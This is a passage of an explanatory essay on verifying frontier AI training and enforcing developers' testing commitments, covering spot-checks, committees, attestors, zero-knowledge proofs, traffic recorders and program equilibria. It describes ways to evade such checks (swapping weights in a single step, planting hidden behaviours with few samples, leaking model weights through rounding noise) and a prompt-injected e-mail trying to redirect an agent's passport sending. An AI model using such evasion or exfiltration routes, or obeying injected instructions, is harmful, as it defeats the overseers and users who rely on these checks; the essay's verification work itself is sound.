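A broadcasts only the root. To open step 3, A reveals the step's record and salt, h₄, and h₁₂. B computes h₃ from the record and salt, h₃₄ from h₃ and h₄, and the root from h₁₂ and h₃₄. If the result matches what A broadcast, the record is the one A committed to, unless A has found a collision. For a run of a million steps, the tree has 20 levels, so A must send 20 hashes with each record, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

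A needs to broadcast the root, as it does the digest of a test plan, because otherwise it could keep one record of the run for B and another for C. It should broadcast a new root regularly, say once a day. If it broadcast a root only at the end, it could rewrite the record after seeing how the model turned out.

Opening a few steps while the rest stay secret is a case of selective opening, which the ordinary definition of hiding doesn't cover. Salted hashes should be safe here if SHA-256 behaves like a random oracle.

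### Choosing the steps to check

Suppose a fraction q of A's steps are false and B checks k steps picked at random. Each pick misses the false steps with probability 1 − q, so B catches at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k.

If 1% of the steps are false, 300 checks catch A about 95% of the time, regardless of the length of the run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) applies the same calculation to records of network traffic, where 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching cheating if 0.1% of the records are false.

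B must pick the steps to check after A has committed, or A will carry out only those steps honestly. Hashing the root is not a safe way to pick them, because A can influence the root. If 1% of the steps are false, A has about a 1 in 20 chance of passing 300 checks. A could change a salt, recompute the root, and see which steps it selects, repeating this until none of them is false. That would take about 20 attempts of only a few hashes each. The picks should therefore also depend on a number that nobody knows until A has committed. The random strings that institutions publish at regular intervals work well for this because they only have to be unpredictable, though they are no use as a set-up for composable commitment.

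The formula gives a much lower chance of detection if A needs only a few false steps. A could train a second model in secret and swap its weights into the recorded run in a single step. If the run has a million steps, 300 checks would have a 0.03% chance of finding that step. B could also check the steps in which the weights changed most, if B had a reliable way to find them. A would then have to spread the swap over many steps.

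Tampering with the data may not take many steps either. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) cites research which found that planting a hidden behaviour in a language model takes a nearly constant number of samples. These samples make up a smaller share of the steps in a longer run, so B needs more checks.

### Paying a committee to repeat the steps

Whoever repeats a step needs A's weights and data. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a committee repeats the step. The system was designed for a company that pays a cloud provider to adapt an open model and wants to know that the provider did the work.

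The company first publishes the starting model, the data and all the settings. The provider trains the model, saves its state at regular intervals, and posts the Merkle root of the saved states on a blockchain. A hash of the provider's commitments together with a later random value, such as a hash from a new block, determines which intervals to check. Each committee member reruns the training for those intervals, and the majority decides whether to accept the result.

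The members may use different chips, which round numbers differently, so they have to tell rounding errors from cheating. Older systems compared the weights at the end of the interval. Su and colleagues instead compute the gradient twice on the same batch, once with the committee's final weights and once with the provider's. They look at how the differences between the two gradients are distributed across the weights, and reject the interval if the differences exceed certain limits. For safety, they set these limits at three times the values measured in honest runs on ten kinds of GPU.

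In tests, the committee's gradient check rejected every interval in which the provider had left out a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, calculated with lower precision than promised, or altered the data. Su and colleagues then tried a subtler attack, in which the provider pushes the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as it can without failing the check. On Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, this changed 86% of the targeted answers when there was no check and none when the gradient check was used. An older check that compares weights let every attack on this model succeed when the saved states were 2,000 steps apart.

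These results apply only to intervals that the committee opens. A run of a million steps with a saved state every 2,000 steps has 500 intervals. Checking 25 of them adds 14.3% to the computation, and the provider has to store 46 gigabytes, compared with about 90 terabytes if it saved every step. These figures are for a run that trains only 24.9 million of the model's parameters, so the files for a full frontier model would be far larger.

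The system assumes that a majority of the committee is honest, that nobody can alter the ledger, that somebody measured the limits honestly, and that the provider wants to make money. The last assumption matters because checking 25 of 500 intervals catches a single false one only 5% of the time, so the provider pays a deposit that it loses if it fails a check. In the paper's example, a deposit of about $493 is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

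Deterring a frontier developer would take a much larger deposit. Under the formula Su and colleagues use, the deposit must be roughly 21 times what the provider stands to gain from an undetected false interval, ignoring its fee and any savings on computing. If cheating were worth $1 billion to A, the deposit would be about $21 billion. The system also does not keep the model and data private from the committee during a check, so B and C could hardly serve on a committee for A.

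### Checking on the developer's own computers

Liu and Sharma keep the checking on A's side. They want researchers to be able to show that a model came from the training data described in a paper. A small program called an attestor runs alongside the training. For every step, it signs a record that contains hashes of the batch, the optimiser's state, and a "sketch" of the weights before and after. Each record also includes a hash of the previous one, so A can't remove or reorder steps later. The attestor then immediately repeats the step with a probability of 1%.

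B can check the chain of records on a single processor core, without repeating any training. B needs the starting and final weights, but not the data or the training method. If A wants to keep its weights secret, X could perhaps do the check inside an enclave.

To make a sketch, the attestor multiplies each table of weights by a fixed set of random vectors, which gives a much shorter list of numbers. A false change to the weights usually alters the sketch. A false change that leaves the sketch unchanged has to affect many weights, so the attestor is more likely to notice it by repeating the step and comparing one weight at random.

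For a model with 2 billion parameters on two GPUs, all this adds at most 19% to the training time and 11% to the memory. In the experiments, the system caught nearly every attempt to add enough undeclared text to plant a hidden behaviour. Liu and Sharma can prove only a much weaker guarantee. If A changes 1,000 of 2 billion weights in a way that doesn't show in the sketch, the guaranteed chance of catching it in that step is 0.01 × 1,000 / 2,000,000,000, or five in a billion. They tried to find such changes for a model with 100 million parameters, and could not meaningfully alter its answers without being detected. This is encouraging, but a frontier developer could try for longer and with more resources.

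The records can also show whether a particular passage was in the training data, because the attestor hashes every sequence of tokens above a certain length. X could look up its 200 questions after the test and see whether A had trained on them. The lookup would not detect paraphrased questions. Anyone with the records could also find out whether A had trained on a particular book, which A's lawyers may object to.

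This works only if A cannot extract the attestor's signing keys or change its code, even though the attestor runs on A's own machine. Liu and Sharma obfuscate the attestor's program to prevent this, and call this protection an engineering assumption. Cryptographers took about two years to break a well-known early scheme for hiding keys in software. Obfuscation may be enough to stop a student from embellishing a paper, but A employs expert engineers and has models that can find security flaws. The attestor could instead run inside a system that produces a cryptographic proof of everything it does, but this would be slower.

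### Proving the steps instead of repeating them

With a zero-knowledge proof, B would not have to trust a committee or an obfuscated program. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says training is much harder to prove than inference because training takes longer, each step depends on the previous ones, and the process is often random. One of the faster systems takes about 250 seconds to prove one fine-tuning step for a 13-billion-parameter model. Proving a million such steps would take one GPU about eight years.

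One shortcut is to prove something about the finished model and ignore how A made it. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer proves that its committed weights reach a claimed value on a given set of texts. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), the work needed for this kind of proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps. The proof shows B that A has a trained model, but reveals nothing about which data or how much computing went into it.

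In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed a way to prove randomly chosen parts of the run itself:

1. Before training, A publishes a hash that covers a private description of its training procedure, the Merkle root of its data and the Merkle root of its starting weights.
2. An auditor picks random examples from the data. A carries out the first training step on them and proves that it followed the description.
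3. During training, A's chips publish Merkle roots of intermediate results in every layer of the model. Devices that belong to the auditor hash the messages between A's machines.
4. The auditor signs the record so that A can no longer change it, then reveals a random seed that selects a step and some numbers within it. A repeats the calculation and proves that these numbers are correct and match the record.

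If 1% of the numbers in a calculation are wrong, checking 4,605 of them misses the error with a probability of 10^(−20), by the same formula. But this applies only to a step the auditor has picked, so a single false step elsewhere in the run would still be hard to find.

This design covers the rounded arithmetic that the chips perform, unlike Sable and FlashProve, which prove an integer version of the model. It requires the chips to add numbers in a fixed order, which slows them down. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, mostly because of this slowdown. A would also need 81 terabytes of storage to keep the weights from the last 100 steps.

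The design could enforce a limit on the amount of computation in a training run. A commits to a maximum number of operations before the run, and every proof updates a running total. Once the total passes the maximum, A can no longer produce a valid proof. The limit applies only to the run that A has committed to.

Nobody has built the system. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept to take about three years and list thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, the part of each training step that calculates the gradient. Nobody has yet proved it in this way for a model with even a million parameters, and they would have to redesign the protocol if this were impossible. The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, and reinforcement learning after the main training. Frontier developers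 rely on both. A could follow the protocol perfectly and then teach its model something dangerous during reinforcement learning.

The auditor's network devices are needed because A produces all the other evidence and could otherwise invent a consistent record of a run that never took place. B has to trust that the devices record accurately, and the devices can't capture traffic that stays inside one machine. A cheaper version uses network cards with signed software, but it offers less protection against an expert attacker or a dishonest supplier.

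### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

Cankaya and colleagues put the recording devices on every cable that connects the data centre to the outside world. Their proposal builds on earlier ones, including the "digital perimeters" that Ben Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative described in 2025. The devices hash all traffic in both directions and send B only the hashes, while A keeps the data. B can later pick hashes at random, and A must then supply the matching data to a closed facility that repeats the calculations.

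B's processor computes the hashes and sends them to B over an optical fibre. A glass splitter in the fibre lets A see exactly what B receives, so A can confirm that no secrets leave with the hashes. A and B therefore don't need to agree on a chip they both trust.

The device also overwrites parts of each network message that normally contain arbitrary numbers, since A could hide information there. The replacements must be random and chosen by neither side, so A and B produce them with a coin flip based on commitments. Each commitment should include its sender's name to prevent one side from copying the other's. A copied commitment would make the result predictable, and outsiders who can predict these numbers may be able to hijack connections.

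A could still hide information in its model's answers, because repeated calculations don't match the originals exactly and B has to tolerate small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Forcing the chips to calculate in a fixed order would prevent most of this leakage.

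The device makes it harder to get the results of a secret run out of the building, but it doesn't stop the run, and its designers intended it for data centres that answer customers' questions. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, notes that monitoring training would require either a boundary around the whole cluster or recorders on the much busier cables inside it. The draft also describes a closed facility with at least three separate computers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party. All of them repeat the same calculation, and the facility releases the result only if their answers match. This makes it hard for any one side to fake a result, although a faulty computer can block a correct one.

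| Design | Tested on | Added cost | What B has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, by Su and colleagues | 24.9 million trained parameters in the cost test | 14.3% more computing | Most of the committee, the ledger, the measured limits, and A's wish to keep its deposit |
| Attestor, by Liu and Sharma | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time | An obfuscated program on A's machine |
| Zero-knowledge proofs, by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Not built | 2% to 10%, estimated | The auditor's network devices |
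| Traffic recorder, by Cankaya and colleagues | Not built | A few months' work for a small team to build a demonstration | Its own processor, and guards who make sure there is no other way out |

The attestor seems the most practical of the four for a check next year if the developers mainly worry about carelessness. None of them yet seems good enough for two governments that expect each other to cheat.

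### Runs that A does not declare

A commitment covers only what developer A puts into it, so A could commit to a harmless run, pass every check, and train a more dangerous model in another building.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four parts. B needs to know that A's declared runs took place as described, that they followed the rules, that A's known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that A has no hidden data centres. If A cheats, it will choose the violation that is hardest to detect, so the system is about as reliable as its weakest part. Better proofs about declared runs therefore add little once using a hidden data centre is easier than cheating in a declared run.

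For known data centres, B can compare the work A has declared with the work the chips could have done, which electricity meters roughly indicate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates power monitoring as usable today, but only for coarse detection. Power monitoring cannot by itself distinguish AI training from climate simulations, and no published study has measured how often it raises false alarms.

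Coarse detection may not be enough. Baker and colleagues are concerned with runs that use thousands of chips for several months, and in a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 3% error in the accounts could hide 3,000 of them. A could also claim that its software is less efficient than it is and use the spare time for a second run. To catch this, B would have to know how much time and power the declared run should have taken, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

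B could also check that the machines have no room for undeclared work by filling their spare memory with random data, then asking for pieces of it and allowing too little time to fetch them from elsewhere. According to the working draft, this would take tens of minutes for the main memory of a group of servers and hours for their built-in drives, and training has to stop in the meantime.

Finding hidden data centres requires different evidence. Inspectors can count the chips in known data centres and compare the total with a register of chips sold. It helps that few companies make advanced AI chips, though for Google's own chips B would need figures from the factories that make them. Inspectors can also use infrared satellite images to look for heat from large undeclared data centres.

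Chips that count their own operations would make the accounts more exact. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such counters, and four more years to get them into enough data centres. If the work had started when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, the counters would come into wide use between late 2031 and 2034. B would also have to believe that the chips contain no hidden flaws. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ilhan and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which found that no single way of checking a chip's design and manufacture is enough against a highly capable adversary.

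Baker and colleagues think that governments could eventually combine six largely independent kinds of evidence. The three technical kinds are security features in the chips, recorders on network cables, and sensors such as power meters. They expect that a determined state could get around these until researchers make substantial progress. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work, which need relatively little preparation. How well these work depends on how many people know about a secret run and how loyal those people are. A large training run needs many skilled people, so for the next few years B's best evidence of an undeclared run may come from A's employees.

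## Getting developers to act on what they have committed to

Suppose an employee of A tells B that A has skipped half the tests in its plan. B now knows this, but none of the protocols described so far would make A run the skipped tests.

A cryptographic commitment fixes a value but, unlike a promise, doesn't concern what somebody will do later. A's sealed plan can prove that A intended to run 40 tests and halt if the model failed any of them, but A can still run only 20, see the model fail five, and carry on. Both impossibility theorems are only about fixing and sharing values, so neither limits how firmly A can bind itself to run the tests.

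Cryptography does make a broken promise harder to deny, because A can't claim afterwards that its plan contained only 20 tests. The developers can also agree to count it as a failed test if A won't open its plan, so that A gains nothing by refusing. Whether A then halts depends on what it would lose by carrying on.

### When skipping a test pays

Suppose A and B are each about to release a model, and the tests would delay a release by two months. The table shows invented profits in millions of dollars, with A's first.

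| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| A skips | 80, 0 | 20, 20 |

Both developers prefer mutual testing to mutual skipping, perhaps because an accident with either model would hurt the whole industry. But A earns 30 more by skipping if B tests, and 20 more if B skips. The same is true for B, so in this prisoner's dilemma both skip and each earns 20.

Now suppose that a developer that skips has to pay a fine F with probability p, the chance that somebody catches it. If B tests, A earns 50 by testing and 80 − pF on average by skipping. Skipping stops paying when

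pF ≥ 30.

If the chance of detection is one half, the fine must be at least $60 million. If a committee repeats 25 of 500 training intervals and only one of the 500 is false, the chance of detection is 5% and the fine must be at least $600 million. These fines are also enough if B skips, because A then gains only $20 million by skipping too.

A large fine can't always make up for a poor check. Let q be the probability that the check wrongly accuses a developer that did test. The condition becomes (p − q)F ≥ 30. With p = 50% and q = 10%, the fine must be $75 million, and an honest developer loses $7.5 million on average, which it can accept. With p = 5% and q = 4%, the fine must be $3 billion. An honest developer would then lose $120 million on average, and both developers would be better off without an agreement.

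B can replace part of the fine by threatening to skip its own tests. If B catches A before either model is out and then skips too, A earns 20 instead of 80. Skipping stops paying when

p ≥ 30 / (60 + F).

Even without a fine, a 50% chance of detection is enough to get a developer to keep its commitment. This only works if B finds out in time to react, so daily records of a training run are more useful than an audit a year later. The public may not like the punishment, because it means a second untested model, this time from B.

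The threat can also extend to later releases. Suppose B would always detect a breach by A and never test again afterwards. A then gains 30 once and loses 30 on every later release, so A does better by testing if each release matters to it at least half as much as the one before. A developer that expects its next model to decide the race won't care much about the releases after it, so the threat is weakest when the developers most need it.

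### Deposits, contracts and laws

Fines only work if someone can collect them, so each developer could leave a deposit with an escrow agent before training and get it back after opening its plan and showing its results. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues built a simple version on Bitcoin in 2014, in which a committer loses its deposit if it doesn't open its commitment by a deadline. This doesn't need a judge, because a program can check whether an opened plan matches its digest, but it is harder to decide whether a developer ran the tests properly.

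A and B could sign a contract and leave that question to a court. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists well-known problems with this and with some alternatives. Enforcing contracts is expensive, and they never cover every case. For example, if the contract requires fifty hours of testing by experts, A might hire fifty new graduates for an hour each. Reputation can keep A honest only if others can see what A does and A is patient enough to care about the long-term consequences. A and B could also use a mediator, but the mediator may have interests of its own.

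The White House Accord is voluntary and imposes no penalties, but a law could impose them without A and B having to agree. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft of a federal AI law, which is not yet binding. According to Mintz's *AI Washington Report* (2026), the law would require frontier developers to disclose information about their models and have designated independent organisations audit them. The table of contents of *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) also lists protection for whistleblowers, who may be the best source of evidence about undeclared runs.

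### Promises that depend on other promises

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that a promise can solve a prisoner's dilemma only if it is conditional. If A credibly promises to test if and only if B tests, B has to choose between 50 for testing and 20 for skipping, so it tests. If A instead promised to test no matter what B does, B would skip and earn 80.

When both promises are conditional, there may be no way to keep them both, or more than one way. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two shops that each advertise that they will undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. If A and B each promise to do whatever the other does, they keep their promises whether both test or both skip testing.

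The way out is for each promise to depend on the other promise instead of the other's action. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, has the players hand programs to a shared computer, where each program can read the other's text. Suppose that A and B both submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, test. Otherwise, skip.*

Both programs then test. If B submits anything else, A's program skips testing and B earns at most 20. Neither developer can gain by changing only its own program, so the pair of programs is what Tennenholtz calls a program equilibrium.

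*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) counts company bylaws and national constitutions as "programs", along with software. For example, A's board could adopt a rule that A will run the agreed tests if B's bylaws contain the same rule. An ordinary contract also works much like Tennenholtz's program, since it takes effect only if both sides sign the same text. But a contract depends on a court to enforce it, whereas the shared computer runs whatever the players submitted.

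Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, as long as each gets at least what it could secure on its own, which is 20 in the example. Suitable programs could therefore sustain a very lopsided deal in which A always tests and B tests only 40% of the time, earning A 20 and B 68 on average. Conditional promises make cooperation possible but don't settle its terms. If B could publish an irrevocable program first, it could demand such a deal, and A could do little better than accept. The developers can prevent this by sealing their programs and opening them together, though they should talk first, or the programs may not match.

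Requiring identical text is also fragile, because one extra comma makes both programs skip. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that cooperate only if they find a mathematical proof, up to a certain length, that the other program will cooperate with them. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two such programs cooperate if the length limit is high enough, even though each seems to depend on the other cooperating first.

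Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains this. Roughly, if we can prove that "if X has a proof, then X is true", we can prove X. Let X be the statement that both programs test. If X has a short enough proof, both programs find it and test, which makes X true. This reasoning is what Löb's theorem requires, so X has a proof, and the programs find it. Duclaux and colleagues wrote their version of the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

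Another kind of program tests with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its action. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that this program and the proof-seeking one cooperate with each other, so A and B can choose different approaches. If ε is 1%, two copies of the simulating program simulate each other about 100 levels deep on average. With three developers, a program that simulates has to simulate both of the others. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε their number grows exponentially and A, B and C can't use the simplest version of the program.

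Some fair outcomes require a joint lottery. Suppose an evaluator has time to test only one model before a deadline, and neither A nor B gets the slot if both insist on it. Kalai and colleagues let each player submit three things: the lottery it wants, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If both name the same lottery, the fractional part of the sum of their numbers decides the result. Neither player can bias the result as long as the other picks its number at random. If they name different lotteries, each takes its fallback action, which it can choose to limit the other to what that player could secure alone.

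The commitment folk theorem shows that, for any two-player game with finitely many actions, one set of commitment devices can support every outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. This includes outcomes that need a joint lottery, which Tennenholtz's result does not cover. Each player can also decline to commit and play the original game.

### What these promises need from cryptography

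The lottery goes wrong if one player sees the other's number before choosing its own. In a simpler version by Kalai and colleagues, each player submits a 1 or a 2 in a sealed envelope, and player one gets the item if the numbers match. They suggest replacing each envelope with a large number that is the product of either two or three primes. Nobody else can feasibly tell how many primes it has until the owner reveals them.

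This is a cryptographic commitment, and it seems open to the same copying as the sealed coin flip described at the start. If A is player one and submits B's number as its own, A always wins. A ban on identical numbers would stop this particular trick, but developers who base promises on a lottery need commitments that nobody can copy.

If there are three developers, they should also broadcast their rules, or at least the digests, so that all three see the same ones. Tennenholtz's general program compares the texts of all players, and if C's differs, A's and B's programs both punish C. This works because one computer holds all the texts. If C could send its real rule to A and a different one to B, A might start punishing C while B carried on testing, even though both were following their own rules correctly.

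A digest also reveals any later change to a rule. Such changes are one of the problems that *Conditional Recall* raises for program equilibrium. But a digest can't show that A's staff follow the rule. For that, B needs the evidence about tests and training runs, though it doesn't have to be complete. In experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, programs that received only partial information about each other could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and more information led to more cooperation.

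Developers may object to showing rivals how they make decisions. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) says it may be impractical for agents to reveal their strategies or source code. Disclosure is easier for a company, which can publish a one-page rule about testing and keep everything else private.

### Machines that enforce a promise

B and C don't have to trust A as much if A cannot break its promise. Ansari describes proposals for a training run that starts only when every required party has signed it cryptographically, like a missile that two officers have to launch together. In the running example, A would broadcast a digest of its planned run, and A's chips would wait for signatures from B and C. The signatures could expire every week unless B and C renewed them, which would enforce a promise to halt. Under a related proposal in the survey, a chip would slow to 1%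 of its normal performance once its licence ran out.

As of April 2026, nobody had built a prototype of training that needs several signatures, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative, the lowest of four grades. It is unclear who should hold the keys, who should choose the signatories, and what should happen if one of them doesn't answer. The last question is serious when the signatories are rivals. If all three developers have to sign, B can stop A's training by not responding. If only two have to, B and C can approve each other's runs and block A's.

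*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives a more detailed design for promises that AI agents have to keep. The agent runs inside a system called the Airlock, which is its only connection to the outside world. To use a tool, for example to make a payment, the agent has to supply a proof that the contract will still hold whatever happens during the call. The Airlock computes what has to be proved from the contract, a description of what the tool can do, and what the agent can see. The agent has to find the proof, which can be hard, and the Airlock runs the tool only if the proof is correct.

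In one example, a travel agency's agent books a trip for a family. It may spend at most €2,000, book only hotels rated 7 or higher, and send the family's passport only to the consulate.

- The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no recorded rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses. When the agent then asks for a rating, the hotel gets a 5, which is too low.
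- An e-mail tells the agent to send the passport to a different address. The Airlock blocks this as well, without having to recognise the e-mail as an attack.
- Once the agent proves that it has booked every night and obtained the visa, the Airlock pays the agency €300 that the family deposited beforehand. The family can't withhold the money.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's clauses hold at every moment of the contract, even if the agent is malicious. They assume that the proof checker accepts only valid proofs, that the tool descriptions cover everything that can happen, that the Airlock's start-up and control routine respects the clauses, and that the Airlock runs as designed. They have formalised the construction in Lean, but they haven't yet measured whether agents can find the proofs in time or what the system costs to run. The paper covers one agent with one contract.

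Developers could use the same idea for a clause such as "no release until the model has passed the agreed tests", though this is an inference from the design. Besides controlling A's agents, the Airlock would have to hold the only copy of the weights, as it holds the family's passport, because otherwise A's staff could release another copy. B and C would check by attestation that the right Airlock is running, so they would have to trust the hardware maker. The clause also has to be complete. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that a travel contract might require a flight and a hotel but omit the requirement that their dates match. A testing contract might similarly omit the requirement that the model A releases is the one it tested.

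### What developers have promised, and what antitrust law allows

Some developers' safety policies already depend on what rivals do, but mostly by allowing a developer to lower its standards if rivals lower theirs. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic reserved a similar right in its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Companies revise these policies often, so the current wording may differ.

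These clauses resemble the two promises to do whatever the other does. They are equally consistent with every developer keeping its safeguards and with every developer dropping them. They are also vague, because each company decides for itself whether a rival has fallen short and how to respond. B therefore can't tell from A's policy what A will do.

Promises to stop are rarer. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including senior executives, signed a statement about slowing down, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They asked the US government to support work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI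 development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), but didn't promise to slow down themselves. Such tools might check, for example, whether a group of chips is only running models and not training them, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. A developer could make its own pause depend on a check like that.

In the United States, a "we stop if you stop" agreement may also be illegal. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the association argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

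In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said his company would not wait for one.

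A conditional promise works only if rivals can read it, but then a plaintiff can quote it too. Courts have reason to be suspicious of conditional promises, because they can help companies exploit customers. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that when every seller promises to match its competitors' prices, each seller may do best by charging the monopoly price.

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. The companies may not need an exemption for all of their joint work. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law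 allows more joint safety work than the debate suggests. Lawyers still disagree about how much it allows, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), asks contributors whether the law should treat a coordinated slowdown as ordinary safety cooperation.

An agreement to run certain tests and publish the scores seems easier to defend than an agreement to slow down, because each developer can still release its model whenever it is ready. A promise to halt after a failed test is riskier, since it can keep a product off the market. Letting B and C veto A's training runs would probably be the hardest to defend, so a government agency or another neutral body would be better suited to hold that veto than a competitor.
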